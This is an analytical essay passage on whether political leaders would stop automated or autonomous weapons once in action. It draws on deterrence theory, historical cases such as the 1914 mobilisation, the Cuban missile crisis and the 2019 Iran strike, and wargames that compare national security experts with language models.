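A leader who is losing is probably the most tempted to let the machines run. Suppose that halting now means a bad peace, worth −10 to the country. Continuing has a 20% chance of rescuing the war, worth +10, and an 80% chance of ending in a crushing defeat, worth −30. On average, continuing is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 30 = −22, so the country would be better off halting. But suppose the leader would fall from power after either a bad peace or a crushing defeat. Halting then gives the leader no chance of political survival, while continuing gives a 20% chance. Political scientists call taking that chance "gambling for resurrection". *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*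 (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) uses the idea to explain why a leader might automate nuclear weapons, but it applies at least as well to leaving an automated system switched on.

On this reasoning, a leader is most likely to stop the system when it has clearly made a mistake and the war is going tolerably well, and much less likely to do so when the mistake is in doubt and the war is going badly. A government also has the most reason to loosen the limits on its weapons when a war is going badly.

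### Threats that leave something to chance

Some leaders may decide before the fighting starts that they don't want to be able to stop the system. The American economist Thomas Schelling explained why in the 1960s, when he studied how a government can make a believable threat to do something that would also be a disaster for itself, such as starting a nuclear war with an enemy that can strike back.

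Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". Instead of threatening to start the war on purpose, the government can take steps that raise the risk of war starting without anyone choosing it, and leave the opponent to decide whether to live with that risk. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell Schelling's example of two mountain climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump, the other has no reason to believe it, because both would die. But if the first moves to the edge and lifts one foot, both could fall by accident, and the other may give in to get away from the edge.

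The game of chicken involves a related kind of threat. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both may die. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it, because the other driver then has to swerve or crash. Theorists call this tying one's hands. It fails if the other driver doesn't see the wheel go, and it kills both drivers if they both do it at the same moment.

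Governments have made it harder for themselves to back down by making public threats, putting missiles on high alert and giving junior officers the authority to fire. (American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority over nuclear weapons in some circumstances.) In each case, somebody still has to decide to launch, and that person may refuse to start a catastrophe. An automatic system leaves less of that decision to people, and the consequences of a nuclear war won't stop it from launching unless its designers program it to take them into account.

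Johnson adds that a machine may make it easier for the opponent to back down. If the danger comes from something neither leader controls, the crisis is less a contest of wills, so the leader who backs down loses less reputation.

However, as Schwartz and Horowitz note, people still have to design and activate the system, and depending on its programming, they may also have to refrain from overriding it. A leader may therefore still be able to take back control after the system is activated.

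### An automated blockade of Cuba

In a 2019 thought experiment, Michael Horowitz imagined autonomous ships carrying out the American blockade of Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. The experiment was part of a study of two features of autonomous weapons, their greater speed and the reduced human control over battlefield choices, according to GovAI's summary of a talk, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*.

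Suppose President Kennedy had told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the ships would automatically fire on any vessel that crossed the line. If Khrushchev believed him, he could not hope, as he could with ordinary warships, that a captain would hesitate or that Kennedy would change his mind. Only Khrushchev could prevent a battle, by turning his vessels around. But he couldn't inspect the software, and he would have had good reason to suspect that a president afraid of nuclear war had kept a way to call the ships off.

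Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, works through a similar blockade by an unnamed country. The outcome depends on whether the ships work reliably and whether the approaching fleet believes they do. If both are true, the blockade is a tripwire, which Sacks considers the most stable arrangement. If the ships are unreliable but the fleet believes in them, the defender is bluffing, and the bluff lasts only until somebody finds out. If the ships are reliable but the fleet doubts them, the attacker is left guessing. If the ships are unreliable and the fleet doubts them, neither side knows what will happen, which is close to Schelling's two climbers at the edge. Sacks therefore recommends testing such weapons where opponents can watch.

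Sacks assumes that the ships stay in autonomous mode permanently, so the defending leader makes no further decisions. If the leader can override the ships, the attacker also has to estimate the chance, *q*, that the leader will do so. The attacker gains *G* if the leader overrides the ships and loses *L* if they fire. Crossing the line is worth *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L* on average, which is positive only if *q* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

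Let *G* be 10. If the machines would respond with nuclear weapons, *L* might be 90, and the attacker should cross only if an override is more than 90% likely. If they would sink a few ships, *L* might be 15, and an override need only be more than 60% likely.

| Invented figures, with *G* = 10 | Nuclear response (*L* = 90) | Conventional response (*L* = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker crosses if *q* is above | 0.90 | 0.60 |
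| The same, if the weapons fail to fire one time in five | 0.875 | 0.50 |

An attacker who raises the estimate of *q* from 0.5 to 0.7 would now cross the line against the conventional threat but not the nuclear one. Conventional threats therefore depend more on what the opponent expects the leader to do. An opponent facing robotic warships has good reason to study the president's speeches, poll numbers and past decisions to back down. Doubts about whether the weapons will work also matter more in the conventional case. If the attacker thinks they fail to fire one time in five, the conventional threshold falls by ten percentage points and the nuclear one by only two and a half.

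The threat fails only if the override succeeds, so *q* covers the communications link and the weapon's response to the order as well as the leader's will. With the invented probabilities used earlier for the four conditions, *q* is 0.34 for a leader who would stop the weapon half of the time and 0.62 for a more willing one. Both threats deter when the leader is hesitant, but the conventional threat narrowly fails to deter when the leader is more willing. The more willing leader is still the safer one to have if the ships start firing by mistake.

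This comparison doesn't show that nuclear threats are more believable, because it holds *q* fixed. In reality, a leader would try much harder to stop a nuclear launch than to save a few enemy ships. If that pushed *q* to 0.95, the nuclear threat would fail as well. This old problem with nuclear threats is why a government might want to automate them and remove the override.

A leader's willingness to fight also explains why robots are a poor substitute for soldiers as a tripwire. The United States has long stationed troops in places where they could not stop an invasion. Leys quotes Schelling on what those troops could do instead: "bluntly, they can die." After their deaths, a president could hardly stay out of the war. Nobody would expect a president to go to war over broken robots, so an ally protected only by robots has more reason to worry that Washington will call the robots off.

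Leys considers how the United States could remove that worry in South Korea. It could place autonomous weapons there, programmed to strike if enough North Korean troops crossed the border. To convince South Korea, it would have to make the weapons cut off contact with American commanders as soon as an attack was triggered. But then a software fault or a large military exercise could start a war that no president could stop.

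If opponents fear automated weapons, a leader might prefer to claim to have no override while secretly keeping one, which would bring some of the benefit at much less risk. Schwartz and Horowitz, who tested automated nuclear threats on British members of parliament, expect such bluffs. Outsiders would struggle to check the claim, because governments won't share their source code in case an enemy finds a weakness in it. They would also have reason to doubt it, since leaders hate to give up personal control. The claim might be more believable from an autocrat who distrusts the army, or from a leader who is losing.

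Schwartz and Horowitz add that the opponent doesn't have to be certain that the leader will let the machine run. In the calculation, with *L* at 90, even a one-in-five chance that no override will come should be enough to deter. But a leader caught bluffing will find it harder to convince anyone the next time.

### Always and never

Nuclear planners have faced a version of this problem for decades. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls it the "always/never" dilemma, because leaders want weapons that always work when ordered and never work otherwise. Johnson calls the features that let a proper order through positive control, and those that prevent any other use negative control. Improving one often harms the other. Extra locks make an unauthorised launch less likely, but they can also delay a genuine order. Giving more officers the authority to fire makes a genuine order easier to carry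 out, but it also makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

Stop orders, which an enemy can jam or forge, involve the same dilemma. The leader's wishes may also change during a crisis. On a quiet day, a leader mainly fears an accidental attack, but one who expects an enemy attack within the hour will worry more that the weapons won't fire.

The Soviet Union feared that an American first strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, which would have been a failure of "always", so it built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz in *Out of the Loop*, someone first had to turn the system on. It then monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority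 to launch to a more junior official in a protected bunker.

On this account, people decided whether to switch Perimeter on and whether to fire. The machine only moved the authority to fire from one person to another. A leader who was alive and in contact didn't need to override anything, because the working link kept the system from handing over that authority. Perimeter is therefore a poor precedent for a leader facing a machine already in action. It could also have made restraint easier, since a leader who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was real without giving up the ability to retaliate.

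Accounts of Perimeter differ. Horowitz reports disagreement over how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In Horowitz's version, the system would fire communication rockets to spread the launch order. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a more automatic machine that would launch all the remaining missiles. It also reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on "combat duty", and that a former commander said in 2018 that Russia had improved it. Neither statement shows how much of a role people have in the system today.

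*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) proposed a similar system for the United States. It argued that the US nuclear command system was built for a time when Soviet missiles would have come from far away, leaving time to react. Newer weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, give leaders less time to detect an attack, decide what to do and give the order. The paper therefore proposed an AI system "with predetermined response decisions", a phrase quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), which noted the "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. The president would still decide how to respond, but in advance, without knowing the circumstances of the attack.

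The reaction was mostly hostile. Lowther (2019) acknowledged this two months later in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, and said the proposal's provocative title was meant to draw readers in. One reply in War on the Rocks, the website that had published the proposal, called it "a recipe for disaster" and accused Lowther and McGiffin of misunderstanding current trends, misjudging the nuclear threat and expecting too much of future automated systems.

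Horowitz gives one reason to doubt such systems, which is that engineers would have to train them on simulated nuclear attacks because there is no large collection of real ones, and a flaw in the simulation could cause a false alarm. Lowther and McGiffin (2024) still favor such a system in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They ask whether the present system would let a president make a timely and accurate decision to retaliate, and answer that nobody knows.

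That is a fair worry, but there are other ways to deal with it. Horowitz suggests that accurate software that recognised a launch sooner could give the president more time to think. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest making the nuclear forces harder to destroy. A president confident that enough missiles will survive an attack doesn't have to respond within minutes, and so has less need for a machine to do it.

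Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that lack this confidence to be the most interested in risky automation. They add that governments that fear a coup might automate their nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. The leader of such a country might keep firm control of the stop order while removing most of the officers who could have refused to fire.

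## Leaders who tried to halt military action under way

Heads of government have several times tried to stop forces that were moving or about to move. People operated all of those forces, so none of the cases is a direct precedent for stopping an autonomous system. But each leader had to learn what was happening, decide in the time left, and get the order to someone who could carry it out.

### The Kaiser and the railways

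At five in the afternoon on 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise. Germany planned to send seven of its eight armies against France before turning on Russia. General Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, had left the palace when he received an order to return at once. The German ambassador in London had telegraphed that Britain would keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack it. According to HistoryNet, the British foreign secretary had made no such offer, and the ambassador had misunderstood some vague remarks.

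The Kaiser was delighted and told Moltke to march the whole army east. Moltke replied that this was impossible because the deployment had taken a year to plan, and an army that tried to improvise a new one would arrive as an armed crowd with no food. France was also mobilising and could attack from behind. The Kaiser said that Moltke's uncle, a celebrated field marshal, would have given him a different answer.

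They eventually agreed to complete the deployment as planned, after which Germany could move troops east. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, the Kaiser then telegraphed King George V that for "technical reasons" it was too late to cancel the mobilisation, but that he would not attack France if Britain guaranteed French neutrality.

The Kaiser did stop one division. The plan required the 16th Division to occupy Luxembourg on the first day of mobilisation, because the army needed the railways there. The chancellor objected that this would threaten France and ruin the supposed British offer. Without consulting Moltke, the Kaiser told an aide to order the division not to cross the border. The order went out by telephone. When a colonel brought the telegram confirming it, Moltke refused to sign because he thought the troops would take it as evidence of uncertainty.

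At about eleven that night the Kaiser summoned Moltke to his bedroom and showed him a telegram in which King George said that he knew of no British guarantee. "Now you can do what you like," the Kaiser said, and Moltke sent the division into Luxembourg. (This is largely Moltke's version. He wrote it down three months later, when he was ill, had lost his command and had no papers to consult.)

Moltke may have been wrong about the railways. He never asked General Hermann von Staab, who ran the General Staff's railway department in 1914, whether the change was possible. Staab learned of the exchange only after the war and took it as an insult. HistoryNet reports that he published a book in 1925 to show that he could have moved four armies, about a million men, to the east in ten days. His department practised rerouting trains every year, and the General Staff had kept a separate plan for an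 attack on Russia, though it stopped updating that plan in 1913.

Staab had a reputation to defend and several years after the war to work out his answer, which nobody could test. He and Moltke also disagreed less than it seems. Moltke had told the Kaiser that he could send large forces east once the deployment was complete, and his worry about a mobilised France at Germany's back had nothing to do with trains. Still, the Kaiser had to decide on the word of Moltke alone, who had spent years on the plan and badly wanted to keep it. A president whose commander says that nobody can recall a drone fleet would be in much the same position, unless someone else in the room knew how the fleet worked.

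The Kaiser's order was also based on a mistaken telegram. If Moltke had obeyed at once, Germany would have begun sending its army away from a France that was mobilising and had promised nothing. That might well have been better for the world, but it isn't what the Kaiser thought he was ordering. A machine that always obeyed stop orders would have obeyed this one without checking whether the telegram was right.

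### Kennedy's pauses

In October 1962 President Kennedy blockaded Cuba after the United States found that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles there. On 24 October, the first morning of the blockade, the navy was preparing to intercept two Soviet ships when Kennedy and his advisers, the ExComm, received a note that six Soviet ships had apparently stopped or turned back. A transcript published by the National Security Archive, a research institute, shows that nobody in the meeting knew whether these ships had been heading for Cuba or leaving it. Kennedy told his officials to find out. He also ordered the navy not to intercept any ships for at least another hour, according to *Record of Action of the Third Meeting of the Executive Committee* (Bundy, 1962).

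This pause carried little risk, since a ship that has stopped isn't getting any closer. Kennedy had more trouble with the submarine travelling near the two ships. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, explained that the navy would signal it to surface by dropping practice depth charges, which were too weak to damage it. The State Department had sent the procedure to Moscow the night before and had received no acknowledgement. Kennedy wanted to wait before attacking any submarine, and said he would "much rather have a merchant ship" as the first Soviet vessel the Americans attacked.

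McNamara told Kennedy that delay would be extremely dangerous and that the navy could easily lose a ship, particularly if Washington restricted the commander on the spot at all. Kennedy replied, "OK, let's proceed." He clearly wanted to hold back and had several hours to act on that wish, but he gave way to an adviser with a plausible military argument. McNamara also expected the navy to impose radio silence, so Washington would not know where its own ships were for much of the day. If Kennedy had changed his mind that afternoon, he might have had trouble reaching them.

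Three days later a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy had approved a plan for such an attack on 23 October, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962). Under the plan, he would expect a recommendation to retaliate immediately against the missile site most likely to be responsible. If he was unavailable and the evidence of hostile action was very clear, McNamara could decide in his place.

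The plan therefore left the final decision to a person, and Kennedy used that discretion. In the *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, Bundy asked whether the air force could strike the site that night, and McNamara answered that it was too late and proposed striking at dawn. Kennedy didn't reject the idea, and at one point he suggested carrying out the reprisal without announcing it. But he also wanted to know whether Havana claimed to have shot the plane down, and he pointed out that destroying one site would leave the next pilot exposed to all the other sites.

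In the *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962), Bundy wrote that the response would depend on whether the next day's flights met opposition and on replies from Khrushchev and the head of the UN. Kennedy put a reconnaissance flight planned for that night on hold, and officials later cancelled it.

Kennedy was still considering an attack after the delay. At nine that evening, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), he said that if the Cubans or Soviets fired on American planes the next day, and he knew the result of the UN's talks with the Russians, the United States should destroy the missile sites from the air. Khrushchev accepted a deal the next morning, so nobody knows whether Kennedy would have ordered the strike.

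On one night of the Cuban missile crisis, the generals' advice supported Kennedy's caution, so the usual picture of a president restraining his generals is also too simple. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted a full-scale air attack on Cuba by 29 October, followed by an invasion. But the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* show that when their chairman asked that evening about striking a single missile site, General Curtis LeMay of the air force said no, because it would invite retaliation and "we have little to gain and a lot to lose". The army's chief agreed. They probably disliked a small strike because it would put the Soviets on guard without removing the missiles in Cuba.

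Soviet air-defence officers in Cuba fired at the U-2 without permission from their headquarters in Moscow, according to History News Network's *October 27, 1962*. Khrushchev learned of the engagement far too late to stop it. He was furious and forbade anyone to fire again without his direct order.

In Washington, meanwhile, one of Kennedy's advisers argued that a Russian crew would not fire such a missile by accident. The guess was reasonable but wrong about Moscow's intentions. Leaders could make the same guess about a shot from an enemy's autonomous battery. Kennedy wanted confirmation, and that kind of caution would keep the guess from starting a war.

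### A submarine out of contact

Neither leader knew about the other dangerous encounter that day. American ships and aircraft had hunted the Soviet submarine B-59 until its batteries ran down, and it had to surface to recharge them on the night of 27 October. It carried one nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard.

Arkhipov (1997) recounted in *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* that when the submarine surfaced, destroyers cut across its path, and aircraft passed 20 to 30 metres above it, lit it with searchlights and fired more than 300 cannon shells past it. The lights blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky, and for a moment he couldn't understand what was happening.

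His orders allowed him to use conventional weapons if the navy's commander-in-chief told him to or if someone attacked the submarine, so he could consider himself authorized to use them if he took the cannon fire for an attack. He couldn't easily ask headquarters because communications were unreliable, and the crews had followed the crisis mainly through fragments of American public radio. They learned how close the crisis had come to war only after they got home.

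The most detailed account of what followed comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade and wasn't there. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Savitsky believed war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

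Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, gave a different account. In Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), he recalls Savitsky shouting "We will die, but we will sink them all" while the submarine was still underwater. Orlov says Savitsky then controlled his anger, talked to Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov didn't see the later exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov saw it, but he never publicly confirmed that anyone had called for the nuclear torpedo, and said only that a captain in that position could have dived and gone to war without thinking. The accounts agree that Savitsky was close to a terrible mistake, but differ on when this happened and exactly what Arkhipov did.

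For judging leaders, the disagreement between these accounts matters less than Khrushchev's absence from all of them. He couldn't have learned of the danger in time to stop it, whether or not he was willing. The people on board had to stop it, and a blocked stairway helped them.

A machine in B-59's place would not necessarily have fired. The crew had spent days breathing bad air in heat that reached 60°C in some compartments, and many had fainted. Software would not have panicked or been blinded by a searchlight. But somebody would have had to program it to tell an attack from a violent attempt at signalling, in a situation the Soviet navy had never met. A simple rule such as "cannon fire close to the hull is an attack" would have misclassified all twelve of the aircraft's passes that night.

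### Ten minutes before the strike

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft over the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared to strike three Iranian sites in return, then called off the strikes. Baldor and Riechmann (2019), reporting for the Associated Press, quote his statement that the forces were "cocked and loaded" and that he cancelled the strikes ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that about 150 people could die. He said this was out of proportion to the loss of a drone. Iran said it had held back from shooting down a nearby aircraft with a crew, according to The War Zone's *Here’s Everything We Know About The U.S. Strikes On Iran* (2019). If Iran had killed that crew, the same estimate might not have changed Trump's mind.

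It is unclear how much of the strike on Iran was already in motion. WABE's *Trump Says Strike On Iran Was 'Cocked And Loaded'* quotes a New York Times report that planes were in the air and ships in position. But Trump told NBC that he had not given final approval and that no planes had taken off, although "they would have been pretty soon", according to DW. If the newspaper was right, Trump recalled a mission, whereas by his own account he only declined to start one, which is much easier. Trump also had some reason to prefer the more dramatic version, and he is the source of the claim that he stopped the strike with ten minutes to go.

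The source of the number is equally unclear. Trump said that a general gave it to him. John Bolton, then his national security adviser and a strong supporter of the strikes, later wrote that it came from "someone unnamed". In the passage of Bolton's memoir that The Nation quotes, Trump complains of "too many body bags", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo tries and fails to change his mind.

Trump had approved the attack, or nearly approved it, before he knew how many people it was likely to kill. The forces were doing exactly as ordered, but he changed his mind about whether the order was a good one. This is the clearest case of a leader stopping an attack at the last moment against the advice of senior officials. He would have had no reason to intervene if nobody had given him the casualty estimate, and no chance to if it had come half an hour later.

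Trump's intervention in June 2025 was harder, because the aircraft belonged to another country. On 24 June, hours after he announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran, Israel accused Iran of breaking it with missile fire and sent aircraft to retaliate. Iran denied the accusation. Trump told Israel on social media not to drop its bombs and added, "BRING YOUR PILOTS HOME, NOW!" He also called the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Netanyahu's office later said Israel had destroyed a radar installation near Tehran and held back from further attacks after the call.

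Trump had no authority over Israeli pilots. He could only pressure Netanyahu, whose country depended heavily on American weapons and support, and Netanyahu gave the orders. The distance also helped, because a fighter needs well over an hour to fly the roughly 1,600 kilometres from Israel to Tehran, which gave Trump time to call Netanyahu. Israel still attacked one target, so the result was closer to a reduction than a cancellation.

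Of all these cases, this one comes closest to halting a force that was already fighting. It also shows that the leader who most wants to stop a weapon may not own it. An American president who wanted to halt an ally's drone swarm would first have to persuade the ally, and that might take longer than the swarm needs to arrive.

### The embassy in Belgrade

Leaders can also learn of a disastrous error and carry on. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said that it had meant to hit a Yugoslav military procurement office nearby. By its account, the CIA had worked out the office's position wrongly, and the databases that should have caught the error still had the embassy at an old address. (Many people in China have never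 believed this.)

The bombs hit where the crew aimed them, and the crew had no reason to doubt the coordinates. But the CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that an intelligence officer had questioned the target before the attack, and the warning did not stop it. Together with Arkhipov's story, this shows that a human chain of command gives people the chance to object, but an objection only helps if it reaches someone who will act on it in time.

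President Clinton could not have halted that mission, since he learned of the mistake from its results. He could have halted the campaign in the weeks that followed, but instead he apologised to China. NATO avoided central Belgrade for a while but kept bombing Yugoslavia for more than a month, until the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, agreed to withdraw his forces from Kosovo.

This does not fit well with the idea that a leader will probably stop when the mistake is plain and the war is going tolerably well. The mistake was obvious, but Clinton and his allies treated it as one bad target in a campaign of thousands of strikes, and they still wanted to achieve the campaign's goals. A leader whose drones hit a hospital might reason in the same way, fix the list of targets and keep the drones flying.

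That reasoning is sound only if the mistake is isolated. An old address in a database affects the targets near that address, but a fault in the drones' shared software could recur anywhere. A leader would need to know which kind of fault it was before deciding whether a smaller correction was enough. Officials took weeks to fully explain the embassy bombing, even though they could question the people who had chosen the target.

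### How far the cases carry

The cases show that leaders sometimes stop forces at the last moment, as Trump did in 2019, even after approving an attack and over the objections of people close to them. The cases are much less useful for estimating how often this happens.

One reason is that a halt makes a better story than a decision to carry on. Suppose leaders have a real chance to intervene in 100 operations and halt 20 of them. If historians heard about 80% of the halts but only 10% of the times a leader considered a halt and let the operation continue, they would know of 16 halts and 8 operations that continued. Two thirds of the known cases would be halts, although the true rate was one in five. These figures are invented, but the known cases probably do overstate how often leaders halt operations, because a president who briefly considers a halt and says nothing leaves little evidence.

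Secrecy also distorts the sample. The Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years. Other near-disasters may still be secret, and participants may be least willing to discuss those that came closest to going wrong.

Most of the cases are also about forces that had not yet attacked anyone.

| Case | Had the force in question already attacked? | Who could question or delay the leader's order |
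|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm II, 1914 | No | Moltke and his staff |
| Kennedy's pause at sea, 1962 | No | McNamara and the navy |
| Kennedy and the U-2, 1962 | No | The ExComm and the Joint Chiefs |
| Trump and Iran, 2019 | No | Bolton, Pompeo and the commanders |
| Trump and Israel, 2025 | Yes, for 12 days | Netanyahu and his commanders |
| Clinton and Yugoslavia, 1999 | Yes, for six weeks | NATO's governments and commanders |

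In the four cases where the force had not yet attacked, the leader held it back at least in part. Of the two campaigns already under way, one ended with a final strike and the other continued. Six cases can't support a statistical conclusion, but the difference makes sense. A leader who delays a first attack can still order it later, while halting a campaign may look like admitting it was a mistake and may let the enemy recover. A leader facing an autonomous system already in action would be in the same position as one with a campaign under way, where the historical evidence is thinner and less encouraging.

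No head of government is publicly known to have ordered a halt to military action in 2026 because of something an AI system was doing. Leaders agree to ceasefires in wars where analysts use AI to find targets, but if people launch the strikes, a ceasefire shows that the leader is willing to stop without showing how a machine would respond to the order.

In every one of these cases, the order passed through people who could understand, doubt or delay it, and Moltke did all three. People also supplied the reasons for stopping, such as the estimate of 150 deaths. Sometimes they prevented an attack without any leader's help, as Arkhipov did, and as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a missile warning to be false. With an autonomous weapon, fewer people like Moltke could obstruct the order, so a leader could expect it to take effect sooner, provided that the communications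 link held. But most of the leaders who stopped in time did so because of something they were told, and fewer people would be in a position to notice a problem and tell the leader.

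## Wargames with security experts and with language models

When there is no direct historical precedent, researchers can put other people in a leader's position. In a wargame, players act as officials or commanders in an invented crisis, make decisions in turns and see the results. Some recent games have included weapons run by AI. In others, the players were language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can plan and act through written instructions.

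### What players can reveal about leaders

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) describe a wargame as a way to study how people judge a situation under pressure and with incomplete information. They think the players' reasons are as valuable as their decisions, particularly when a game runs only once or twice, so the discussion afterwards matters a great deal. Games can also reveal possibilities that nobody had considered. Yuna Wong, a game designer at the American research institute RAND, makes this point in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) by recalling Thomas Schelling's remark that people, however intelligent, can't list the things that have not occurred to them.

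A game is much weaker evidence about how often a real leader would do something. The players are usually officials, officers or academics, and nobody dies or loses an election because of what they decide. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also warn that games give players a strong bias towards action that real life does not. A president can often wait a day to see what happens, but a player who has set aside an afternoon for the game will probably want to act.

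The designers also decide what can happen in a game. In a briefing for players, the Hoover Institution (2023), a research centre at Stanford University, asks them to respect the rules even where these seem "counterintuitive or unrealistic". A game wouldn't work without such a request, but it also prevents players from rejecting a premise that a real official might reject.

Comparisons within a game are stronger evidence. If the designers randomly give half the teams a reliable weapon and the other half an unreliable one, a large difference in behaviour is probably due to the weapon's reliability, though a president may not respond the same way.

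### Turning up the autonomy

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame about what happens to deterrence when machines make some of the decisions. The game was set in a future Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had autonomous systems.

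During the conflict, players switched their systems between different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. A government that takes its people out of the loop signals to its opponent that fewer human checks now stand between a provocation and an attack. This is a mild form of tying one's hands, and it is quick and easy because no ships have to move. However, the opponent can't easily see a software setting and may suspect that the government will change it back.

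The speed of the autonomous systems also led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong said in the RAND interview that the machines escalated in ways the humans had not expected and could not manage. The researchers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. But people were killed in the game's fighting, and Wong recalled that "it was a different game after that". A leader may find it easier to stop when only machines have been lost, but that can change with the first human death.

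This game is some evidence that people can set up automated forces and still be surprised by what those forces do. It can't show how quickly real weapons would escalate, because it was exploratory and its machines were imaginary. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals involved in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation.

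### The carrier group near Taiwan

Of these games, the one in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) comes closest to the situation of a leader facing a misfiring weapon. The 214 players were national security experts from the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, other parts of government and universities. They played in 48 teams, each acting as the deputies of the American cabinet, who meet to prepare advice for the president.

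The crisis takes place in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles, China has held large exercises around the island, and an American aircraft carrier and its escorts have arrived nearby. Boats of China's maritime militia, a force of fishing vessels that works with the navy, are manoeuvring dangerously close to the American ships. Some of them have fired light weapons at an American helicopter without hitting it. The American crews are overworked and can't keep up with all the possible threats.

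The commander asks to switch on a new AI system that links the defences of all the ships, tells friend from foe and prioritises targets. It can run by itself or leave the final decision to a person. According to the briefing, full autonomy makes it 25–30% more effective in combat because it fires faster. It has passed its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis, and only the president can authorise it. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

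The teams chose from seven orders and could combine them. Three concerned how much of the work to give to the machine:

- The AI chooses the target and fires.
- The AI chooses the target and a person decides whether to fire.
- A person does both.

The other four were to fire at nearby Chinese vessels with any weapon the commander thought appropriate, to hold fire unless fired upon, to hold fire unless the president approved firing, and to hold fire at all costs. The published text compares the experts' choices with those of language models but doesn't give the number of teams that picked each order. It shows that the experts were less inclined than GPT-3.5 to let the AI fire by itself, and less inclined than GPT-4 to let it choose targets for a person to approve.

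Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time and told others 95–99%. They also varied whether the crew had basic or extensive training. Neither difference had a clear effect on what the experts recommended. This is surprising, because a system that is wrong up to 30% of the time is far more dangerous among fishing boats than one that is wrong at most 5% of the time.

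However, there were too few teams to rule out a sizeable effect. Suppose 12 of the 24 teams that heard the high accuracy figure chose automatic fire, compared with 7 of the 24 that heard the low figure. Chance alone would produce a gap that large (about 21 percentage points) or larger more than one time in ten. An earlier version of the paper, based on 107 players in 21 teams, reported a hint that accuracy mattered but had too few games to be sure. The experts may have cared less about accuracy than one would expect, or the experiment may have failed to detect its effect.

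In the second half of the game, the president has used the weapon, whatever the team recommended. After three days and hundreds of incidents, an American destroyer connected to the system opens fire on militia boats and kills fishermen. Chinese social media users call the fishermen heroes and demand punishment. Each team then faces one of two Chinese responses, chosen at random. China either uses the incident to claim control of the sea and air around Taiwan, or condemns the shooting, announces exercises and calls for calm.

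The experts' plans differed depending on which version of China they faced. That is reasonable, but it suggests that after a machine makes a deadly mistake, officials may focus much of their attention on the opponent's next move.

At this second decision, the players faced nearly the situation a president would, with a weapon that had just killed the wrong people. The form listed military action, sanctions, diplomacy, intelligence gathering, cyber operations and several other responses, but not switching off the weapon. A team could have written that into its general plan, but the published comparison counts only the listed actions, so it doesn't show whether the players would have stopped the weapon.

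### A human in the loop, and a misfire anyway

Joshua Keating, a journalist at Vox, played a later version of the Hoover game in autumn 2025 and described it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). The other players were political staffers from both American parties and specialists on China. Keating's group played vice chairs of the commission that oversees China's armed forces and had to advise President Xi on a similar AI system for defending ships, which had reached 95% accuracy in tests.

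After a tense discussion, the group recommended using the system, but only if a human gave the final order to fire. All the other groups also kept a human in the loop, no matter how dangerous the crisis became. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed some of its crew.

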